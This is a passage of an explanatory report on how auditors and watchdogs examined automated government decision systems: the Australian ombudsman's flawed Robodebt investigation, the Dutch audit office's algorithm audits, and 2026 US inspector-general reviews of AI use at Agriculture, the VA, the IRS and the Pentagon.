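- **18 January.** One of the officials asked a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice for a new opinion. The lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that this was wrong and that pressure from the official had influenced it.
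- **19 February.** Louise Macleod, a senior member of the ombudsman's staff, asked for the legal basis for averaging.
- **23 February.** Staff drafted a reply with both advices attached. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to leave out the one from 2014.
- **24 February.** By now Human Services had given the ombudsman a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned legislative change. Macleod asked Social Services to explain it.
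- **1 March.** Social Services sent both advices in one document. It claimed that Human Services had listened to its concerns and adjusted the process, which was false.

Glenn's office eventually received the 2014 advice, along with a false account of why it no longer mattered. Social Services withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme. An investigator could have tested the claim that the process had changed by asking for the earlier and later versions of the calculation and comparing them.

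Human Services was not candid with the ombudsman either. The Royal Commission found that its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, knew of two internal legal advices covered by the ombudsman's request and did nothing to produce them. It also found that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had stopped work on another legal advice because she feared what the ombudsman might learn. The anti-corruption commission later found that neither woman had engaged in corrupt conduct.

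### How the legal question left the report

According to The Canberra Times, Macleod's team had concerns about averaging, but she could not persuade Glenn to include them in the report. The draft raised questions about legality that the final version left out.

The ombudsman's office sent the draft to Social Services on 10 March and invited comments by 27 March. Inviting comments is sensible because the audited body can point out mistakes, but Human Services officials went well beyond that. One of them, Jason McNamara, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had been trying to influence the ombudsman. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that senior figures at the department effectively wrote the report with the ombudsman.

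Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, also signed a letter stating that the scheme complied with legislative requirements. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked whether his department held any. The ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix.

InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn told the Royal Commission he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. The Royal Commission agreed that he had done nothing to get the question resolved. But according to The Canberra Times, it found that he could have published the draft passage on legality anyway.

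The second criticism is more important. Glenn could not give a binding ruling, and he may have been uncomfortable contradicting two departments on a legal question. But he could have reported that the government's own lawyers had given conflicting advice and that he was not satisfied the practice was lawful. That would have been true, and ministers would have found it much harder to cite his report in the scheme's defence.

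The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, had already ruled on 8 March 2017 in one recipient's case that averaging did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level welfare decisions, so that a department can't lose a case without the public knowing and continue the same practice.

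### What the report meant by "accurate"

The ombudsman's report, published on 10 April 2017, found that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made the decision. By that standard, almost any debt is accurate if the software follows its own formula. The department had also stopped collecting much of the information that would have shown the formula to be wrong. The right criterion was the one in the law, which was what the recipient had actually earned in each fortnight.

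The report itself contains five cases that should have caused more alarm:

| Complainant | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |
| Total | A$16,211.04 | A$1,209.79 |

Reassessment reduced the total of the five debts by about 93%. People with inflated debts are more likely to complain, so these five do not show how large the errors were across the scheme. But the same method produced all five debts, which was a good reason to examine it.

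Glenn noticed that the department did not know how many debts were too high or by how much, and he suggested that it test a sizeable sample. He also thought it unfair to expect people to find payslips from several years earlier. After his office raised concerns, the department stopped adding the recovery fee automatically in some cases. These changes helped the people they reached. But most of his eight recommendations were about explaining the debts more clearly and treating people better, which is little help to someone who doesn't owe the money.

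The government made a similar mistake with human review. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had the department add a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the official at that step was still applying an unlawful rule.

### How ministers used the report

The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the report did not answer the main objections to the scheme, but used its wording to deflect them. Both departments also cited the report, including Pratt's letter. Social Services had told the ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, and could now quote the ombudsman's report to support that claim.

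The next minister, Michael Keenan, also relied on the report. A briefing prepared for him when he took over attributed conclusions to the report that it did not contain. The misunderstanding has persisted, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) stated that the ombudsman had "determined" that the system met legislative and policy requirements, whereas the Royal Commission thought he had avoided the question.

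The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. This is uncertain, because ministers had kept the scheme through months of terrible publicity and might have continued without the report. But a favourable audit can make a bad system harder to stop. After the report, critics had to not only argue with the department but also explain why an independent watchdog seemed to disagree with them.

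Two years later, a new ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations and said he was pleased with their "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). He may well have been right about the progress, but carrying out the recommendations did not make the debts lawful.

### The end of the scheme and its cost

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020.

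The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, probably because it includes people who received a debt notice but never paid. The scheme was meant to save money, but a 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

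The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. Departments sometimes reviewed the individual case, but none of the deaths led them to review the whole scheme.

### What Australia has changed

The ombudsman failed in three ways: his office did not get all the evidence, he deferred to the departments, and his report examined how the system treated people without deciding whether it could lawfully charge them. Robodebt's rule was a division followed by a comparison, and anyone with a year's payslips and a calculator could show what was wrong with it, so none of these failures came from an opaque model. An auditor facing a statistical risk model, like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, could make the same three mistakes and also struggle to understand the model.

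Parliament has done the most to improve the ombudsman's access to evidence. The Oversight Legislation Amendment Act took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Agency heads and their staff must now use their best endeavours to help the ombudsman. The then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, said the law would give the ombudsman full and direct access to records and make it an offence to withhold them. InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* notes that the Royal Commission had also recommended remote access. An investigator with direct access might have found the lawyers' 2014 instructions herself, and would be less vulnerable to refusals like those GAO met when it asked about DOGE.

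Punishing the people who misled the ombudsman has been harder. The Royal Commission found that Wilson and two colleagues had knowingly made false representations to him, according to Government News. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which did not begin its investigation until April 2025. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman, and that a Human Services manager, Mark Withnell, had misled Social Services officials in 2015. It cleared the other four, including one of Wilson's two colleagues. Another of the four was Scott Morrison, who had taken the plan to cabinet as Minister for Social Services and later became prime minister. The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because key admissions they made during its investigation cannot be used in a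 criminal trial.

A statute can do less about deference. The Royal Commission recommended that the ombudsman keep a log of communications with a department during investigations like Glenn's. The log would show who asked for a passage to be removed, and officials might ask for fewer removals if they expected someone to read it. The Commission also wanted the ombudsman to be able to refer questions to the new tribunal. But Glenn already had ways to pursue his legal doubts and did not use them, so another power would help only an ombudsman willing to use it.

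The narrow scope is the easiest failure to avoid. Auditors usually leave policy to ministers, and Glenn declined in the report to comment on the reasons for the scheme. But whether the law allows a calculation is a legal question, not a policy one, and auditors should ask it first when a system is automated because the system repeats the same mistake in every case.

Australia has been slower to regulate automated decisions in general. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated systems in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge decisions, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government agreed in 2023 to create a legal framework and consulted the public on it in late 2024, but Parliament had not passed one when it strengthened the ombudsman's powers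 in early 2025.

A narrower change to the Privacy Act, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. The woman in the example could have learned from such a policy that a computer had helped to calculate her debt, but not that it had divided her income by 26.

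## The Dutch audit office's audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, has examined individual government algorithms since 2020, using a published list of questions. It began this work during a national scandal over childcare benefits. Despite its name, it is not a court of law and cannot order a ministry to switch off a system.

### The childcare benefits affair

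Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the tax administration's Benefits department. From April 2013 to July 2020, the department used a risk model, whose inputs included nationality, to choose which benefit applications its staff would check by hand. According to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report on nine algorithms by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch audit office, the model selected the applications most likely to contain errors, and the department passed on only as many as its staff could handle.

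Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities then penalised families on mere suspicion and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Many had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance going back to 2008. The department did not start using the model until 2013, so officials were evidently capable of treating families this way without it.

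In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the department's harsh treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that algorithms had played a key part, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The government resigned in January 2021.

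The ombudsman found the harm about three years before the data protection authority ruled on nationality. Complaints can show how an agency treated people but rarely why its software selected them.

The audit office originally chose the risk model for its 2022 audit, but dropped the model because the department no longer used it. Auditing only systems in use makes sense if the aim is to fix them, but it also lets an agency avoid an audit by switching a system off, even if its results still affect thousands of people.

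### The framework of 2021

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) started with an inventory. Ministries submitted 86 algorithms that made predictions or recommended actions, 29 of which made decisions automatically. Nearly every ministry admitted that it had no complete list of its algorithms, and the auditors did not check whether the ministries had left any out.

The auditors then wrote a framework of 63 questions, each tied to a risk. The questions fall under four headings, and a fifth, ethics, applies across all of them. The ethical principles are respect for human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and explainability. The table gives a sample question for each of the four headings, with examples of evidence that could answer it.

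| Heading | Questions | Sample question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | Has the agency documented its arrangements with outside suppliers? | The contract, and records of how the agency monitors it |
| Model and data | 24 | Has the agency guarded against bias from its choices about the model? | A comparison of results for different groups, and a record of the design choices |
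| Privacy | 15 | Has the agency assessed the risks to personal data, where the law requires it? | The data protection impact assessment |
| IT controls | 16 | Do staff lose their access when they leave or change jobs? | The list of accounts, compared with the list of staff |

Some of the questions are technical, such as one about "target leakage", which occurs when a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. Suppose a fraud model uses a field showing whether a claimant has received a repayment demand. Officials fill in that field only after they have found an overpayment, so the model will appear very accurate when tested on old cases but will be useless on new ones.

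The auditors took most of the requirements from existing rules, including EU privacy law and an international standard for information security. This makes it harder for an agency to complain that the auditors invented a requirement after the fact.

The auditors tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controlled entry to a site or building. For one system, the agency deliberately withheld the reason an application was flagged so that officials would check it for themselves. This may reduce the risk that officials copy the system's output, but it also makes it harder for them to notice when an application was flagged for a bad reason.

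Two of the three agencies could not adequately prove that their IT controls worked. Outside organisations managed two of the algorithms, and the officials using them assumed the controls were fine without having seen proof. The Netherlands Court of Audit says ministries supplied everything it asked for, even during the first wave of Covid-19, so the lack of proof was a different problem from the refusals GAO met in its DOGE audit.

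The third difficulty was a conflict between privacy and auditing. To comply with privacy law, one agency did not store the data its algorithm used, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly. The audit office suggested changing the law for complex algorithms. A narrower solution might be to keep a small random sample of cases that only auditors may open.

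### How the auditors tested nine algorithms

For the 2022 audit, the auditors looked for algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and types of software. Because they targeted riskier algorithms, their results do not show what share of all government algorithms would fail, as they acknowledged.

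| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency (CJIB) | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau, which exchanges data for municipalities | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) | Scores applications for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
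| Benefits department | Helps assess claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Helps assess claims for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points |
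| National Office for Identity Data (RvIG) | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points |

Four of the nine algorithms automatically made some decisions that directly affected citizens or businesses. The four, which covered driving fitness, housing benefit, pensions and pandemic support, could approve straightforward applications on their own but sent doubtful ones to an official. In 2021, however, the audit office had concluded that the government automated only simple administrative decisions with no effect on citizens. That conclusion was probably too optimistic, since it depended on what ministries had chosen to report.

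The auditors asked each organisation to explain, with supporting documents, how it limited each risk. They also interviewed staff and inspected the models. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the organisation could reply and send more evidence. The auditors then judged the remaining risk. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the risk remained high on any of 12 key elements, so even a system that made good decisions could fail.

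The traffic fines algorithm passed the audit. After a camera records a number plate, the fines agency gets the owner's name and address from the vehicle authority. The auditors found a written agreement on the quality of the vehicle authority's service and regular checks on availability, performance and breakdowns. The agency also controlled who could use and change the system. The algorithm did not use nationality or anything derived from it. It helps that the task, matching a plate to its owner, is so simple.

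The passport photo algorithm is one example of a failure. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management to a supplier under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photo the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. It also had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The algorithm was a black box to the auditors too, which the audit office has said is generally not the case. They warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others, but they couldn't establish whether it did.

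Access was the most common weakness. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. One of the six was the Benefits department, whose system calculates €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. An unauthorised change to a rule in that system could affect many people before anyone noticed.

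### What a pass means

The audit mostly tested whether organisations had their algorithms under control, and did much less to test whether the decisions were right. The published method does not include running the software on test cases or recalculating past decisions. For the pandemic support scheme, the Algemene Rekenkamer noted that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. As a result, nobody knew whether the agency was granting and refusing applications correctly. The auditors did not do the analysis themselves.

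Robodebt might have done fairly well in such an audit. It had a clear purpose, and a department could have documented the formula, restricted access to it and made backups. The Dutch framework does include a check on whether automated decisions comply with the law, which would have exposed the scheme. But none of the 12 key elements that determined the result directly tested whether the calculation matched the statute. A calculation that does not match the statute should fail the audit, even if its paperwork is good.

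### The reaction

The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own IT and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit while the organisations fixed the problems. The officers, who knew the systems well but worked for the departments the auditors had just criticised, said it was. She told the audit office that this gave her enough assurance for the time being.

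Some of the organisations disputed the findings, and the audit office called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The police's Crime Anticipation System predicts crime from past records. If officers used to patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and the system may send them back. The police had not checked for this effect.

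In a reply to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the justice minister argued that the police had limited this risk by using data that their own activity does not determine. The argument seems reasonable for burglary, which victims usually report. It is less convincing for drug dealing, which the system also covers, because the police often learn about dealing only by looking for it. The police could test the argument by comparing predictions with reports from the public alone.

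Another objection was legal, that the auditors should have applied the law on police data instead of general privacy law. In *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, Mutluer and Van Baarle (2022) asked the minister which of the auditors' conclusions would have been different under that law. Applying a different privacy law would probably not have changed the finding that nobody had checked for bias.

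### The 2024 survey

The audit office next asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 systems that the organisations were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer in use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) adds that 120 were in regular use. The police had the most, with 23, followed by the Employee Insurance Agency with 10.

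The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal beforehand. They said that 82 of the 141 abandoned systems had worked as well as expected or better, though they may have rated these generously because nobody would test them again. One reason for abandoning systems was a lack of capacity to develop them further.

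The organisations rated most of their systems as "minimal risk". The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category, because EU law imposes extra duties on high-risk AI. Many of the low ratings may be correct, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text. But the survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so checking the ratings would require examining individual systems.

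Only 5% of the systems were in the government's public algorithm register, although DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) notes that not every system has to be listed.

### The joint handbook and the tests auditors can run

Few audit offices had methods for this kind of work, so those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a shared handbook, first published in November 2020. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Norway's office developed it with data scientists from the other four. The handbook covers machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, and draws on the offices' pilot audits and their experience with ordinary software, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

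The handbook lists risks and suggested tests, and comes with a spreadsheet that guides auditors through them. Its readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but need not be machine learning experts, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. That is realistic for an audit office, which can train existing staff more easily than it can outbid technology companies for specialists. A team also needs someone who knows the relevant law and someone who can check IT controls, since a data scientist may not notice that an accurate model was built around the wrong legal question.

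How much an auditor can test depends on what the agency provides:

- **Documents and interviews** show what the agency intended and who is responsible. They cannot show that the software does what the documents describe.
- **Past inputs and results** let the auditor recalculate decisions that follow fixed rules and compare error rates between groups.
- **A working copy of the model** lets the auditor change one input at a time, for example nationality, and see whether the score changes.
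- **The code and training data** let the auditor look for the cause of a problem and check whether retraining the model removes it.

An auditor who has the data can compare groups with simple arithmetic. Suppose investigators check claimants at random and clear 1,000 Dutch citizens and 1,000 foreign citizens of fraud. The model had flagged 50 of the Dutch and 100 of the foreign citizens, so its false alarm rates are 5% and 10%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 5-point gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

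The random checks matter because agencies normally investigate only the people a model flags, so they never learn how many of the others were innocent. An agency that wants an auditable model should therefore set aside some of its investigators' time for cases chosen at random.

If changing nationality does not alter the score but the gap remains, another input may be acting as a proxy for it. Low literacy, for example, can indicate ethnicity, according to the Dutch auditors. An auditor also has to check what government software uses nationality for rather than simply ban it, because housing benefit legally depends partly on nationality or residence status.

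Rotterdam's model for flagging suspected welfare fraud shows how much full access can reveal. The city built it with the consulting firm Accenture and began using it in 2017. Rotterdam's own audit office warned in 2021 about the risk of biased results. Journalists later obtained enough access to examine all 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, as well as the basic design choices and the effects on different groups (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). A national audit office with statutory powers should be able to do the same.

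Auditors also need enough suitable systems to practise on. The UK's National Audit Office wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many machine-learning models in public decision-making, though it expected to see more.

### Language models and agents

The Dutch auditors' framework for testing algorithms covers both simple rules and machine learning, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. None of the algorithms they tested in 2021 and 2022 was a language model or an AI agent, but many of the framework's questions would also apply to those systems. One is whether anyone holds access rights that should be split between different people. An agent that can both approve a payment and change the recipient's bank account would fail that test, as would a human official with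 the same access.

The framework's questions about data are harder to apply. They cover whether the government fully controls the data behind a model and whether those data are representative. A ministry that rents a language model from a vendor will usually have to answer "no" to the first and "we don't know" to the second. If every rented model gets the same bad mark, the mark does little to help an auditor identify the dangerous ones.

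For these systems, auditors will probably have to rely more on testing. They could write 200 invented benefit cases with known correct answers, submit each one several times, and count the errors and how often the answer changed between attempts. They would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model. To test an AI agent, they would need to run it in a copy of the agency's systems, so that they could see what it did without affecting real claimants.

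Audit methods are still developing. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand and Hoffmann, 2025) addresses the problem for national audit offices. But better methods will not help if the vendor can refuse access. The Dutch auditors recommended that agencies settle their requirements when they buy an algorithm. For a language model, the contract should at least let auditors test the model, require the vendor to announce changes, and specify who keeps the records.

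## Inspectors general audit AI in three United States departments

American inspectors general (IGs) can audit agencies against the White House budget office's rules for how they may use AI, whereas the Dutch auditors had to write their own questions before auditing an algorithm. In 2026 three IGs applied the White House rules to the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

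### The White House rule

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced a Biden-era memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21. Budget director Russell Vought signed the new memo. Much of it is meant to get agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but it keeps safeguards for "high-impact AI".

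The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud in government services. An agency may decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but an official must give the reasons in writing and the agency must publish a summary.

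By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document seven practices for every high-impact use:

- **Testing before deployment.** An agency that cannot see the code must test in other ways, for example by sending the system queries and examining the answers.
- **An impact assessment.** This covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
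- **Monitoring** for errors and for changes after deployment.
- **Training** for the staff who use the system.
- **Human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Human review and appeal**, when appropriate, for people whom a decision harms.
- **Feedback** from users and the public.

If a high-impact use of AI does not meet the required practices, the agency must safely stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The officer can also exempt small, short pilots by certifying them. Because the officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency, the officer has a reason to grant waivers generously.

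The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have required an impact assessment for Robodebt's fixed formula.

### Missing authorisations at Agriculture

In May 2026, the Agriculture Department's Office of Inspector General published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a report on whether the department had put cybersecurity controls on its AI systems. Between July 2025 and March 2026, inspectors interviewed technology officials, read policies and checked the 82 AI uses the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory.

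Department rules require every system to have an authorisation to operate, a senior official's decision to accept the system's remaining risks and let it run. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses had started without one. Seven of the other nine had all the required documents. A missing authorisation does not prove that a system is insecure, and the IG wrote only that the systems "could be vulnerable".

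The IG also could not verify that the department's AI inventory was complete or accurate. The department compiles it by asking the people in charge of AI uses to report them once a year. The IG warned about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval from the technology office. The department still met the memo's requirement to publish an inventory every year, because a list can meet that requirement without being verified as complete.

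The inspectors then picked eight uses that, from their descriptions, might be high-impact, and asked how the department had classified them. The technology office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published an AI strategy and a compliance plan, but it had not updated its policies, written one for generative AI or put the seven practices in place. The IG said this happened because the department had put adopting AI ahead of controlling it.

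The department agreed to all four recommendations. It promised:

- a purchasing checklist to keep the inventory current, by 30 June 2026;
- a rule requiring an impact assessment for every AI use, by 30 September;
- a review of its technology policies, by 31 December;
- a process for checking risks and authorisations when AI enters a system, also by 31 December.

The purchasing checklist should catch most of what the department buys, but it would miss a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser, which is the kind of shadow AI that worried the IG.

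The IG did not recommend switching off any AI systems. The duty to stop applies only to high-impact uses, and the department had not identified which uses those were, so the duty could not yet be applied to its systems.

### Chatbots in VA clinics

VA staff can use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor pastes in clinical details with an instruction, or prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned of a possible risk to patients in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published the full results in June in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

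The VA could not measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. They classed 79 (59%) as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. Staff who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so this share is a poor guide to how the chatbots are used in general. But the prompts do show that staff used the chatbots for clinical work, which the VA was supporting with training and tip sheets.

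The inspectors then compared the chatbots with Ambient AI Scribe, a tool the VA is piloting that listens to appointments and drafts notes. The VA had classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards, but it had not done so for the chatbots, even though most of the clinical prompts had a similar function. VA leaders likened the chatbots to a search engine. The IG rejected the comparison because chatbots compose new text rather than find existing pages.

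After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as support and that staff always make care decisions (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). If so, the chatbots' output might not be a "principal basis" for a decision. But under the memo, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it, and the official's argument would also exempt the scribe.

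The VA applied the label to 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory, so it does not seem to avoid the label in general. A likelier explanation is that the labeling system suits single-purpose tools. The scribe has one job, which someone can assess, but a general chatbot becomes a clinical tool only when a doctor types a clinical prompt. Nobody in the VA was checking those prompts centrally.

The inspectors also looked for signs of harm by searching the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI. They found none. This is weak evidence that the chatbots harmed nobody, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which notes a chatbot had helped to write. The search would have missed any harm for which staff recorded only the medical result.

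The IG recommended that the VA define which clinical uses it permits, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and add AI to its patient-safety monitoring. The VA agreed to the last two and agreed "in principle" to the first. It set April 2027 as the target for all three, a year after the memo's deadline.

The early warning had already helped by June, when the VA had put a patient-safety representative on an AI committee and was planning an AI category for safety reports. In the meantime, the VA had enabled web search in Copilot Chat, so the tool it will have to assess differs somewhat from the one the inspectors reviewed.

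### How the IRS chooses returns to examine

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the IRS, examined five high-impact uses of AI that help select cases for the agency's examiners. Selection errors can force honest taxpayers to prove their figures or let tax cheats go undetected. All five uses draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse.

Two of the five AI uses had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's (2026) description of the September report. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no record of data testing. The IG chose particular kinds of use, so these proportions cannot be generalized to all 225 AI uses that the IRS listed in December 2025.

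Programme managers and data scientists told the auditors that their teams had checked the data and judged it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes the IG's finding that managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" these checks. The teams may well have done the checks, but without records, neither an auditor nor the next person to take over the model can tell whether they did.

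The warehouse's web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Choosing which returns to examine looks very much like an operational decision. The warning makes the missing test records harder to excuse, although it does not show that the data were wrong.

The IG recommended that the IRS complete assessments that meet the memo's requirements and adopt standard checks on data quality. The IRS agreed to both. It said it had introduced the data checks on 13 July 2026 and would finish the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. IRS managers also said that, as of July, the Treasury had given them no guidance on applying the memo. That is a weak excuse, because the memo lists what an assessment must contain and the IRS had adopted its own policy in February.

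Under M-25-21, the IRS should have stopped using any high-impact system that did not comply by April, unless it had a waiver. In its two recommendations, the IG instead asked the agency to complete the paperwork. That may be sensible, since switching off a selection model could leave examiners with worse targets, but it meant the agency faced very little consequence for missing the deadline.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

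An agency also needs people who can do the tests and write the assessments. The Pentagon set up a Responsible AI Division to help its components use AI properly, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the division on 14 October 2026. In February, only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled, according to Military Times (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished.

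The division also runs a council where the Pentagon's components discuss common problems, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, and officials for four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these answers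 may improve. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage, but its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations, on defining who is responsible for AI work and on identifying its AI workforce.

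### Why the label matters so much

M-25-21 lets each agency decide which of its systems are high-impact. The seven practices, the reports on waivers and the duty to stop using noncompliant systems all depend on that decision. If an agency doesn't label a system high-impact, it does not have to write an impact assessment for it, and an auditor cannot fault the agency for not having one.

The presumption that the 15 listed uses are high-impact is of limited help because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official who believes that staff make the real decision can conclude that the presumption never applied. The memo requires written reasons when an agency takes a listed use out of the high-impact category, but not when the agency never considered the use to be listed. The VA's inventory had a category for uses presumed to be high-impact but later found not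 to be, and that category was empty.

The labels also affect which systems auditors examine. The tax audit covered five uses that the IRS had classed as high-impact, so the agency received criticism for systems it had labelled honestly. An agency that classes fewer uses as high-impact will look better in such an audit. Dutch organisations had a similar incentive to rate their AI as low-risk.

Auditors can reduce this problem by also examining systems that aren't labeled high-impact. The Agriculture inspectors did this when they chose eight uses based on their descriptions. The VA inspectors did it better by comparing two tools that do the same job and asking why the department treated them differently. The budget office could help by requiring a sentence or two of reasons for every "not high-impact" decision, which would be a small burden even for the VA's 152 decisions.

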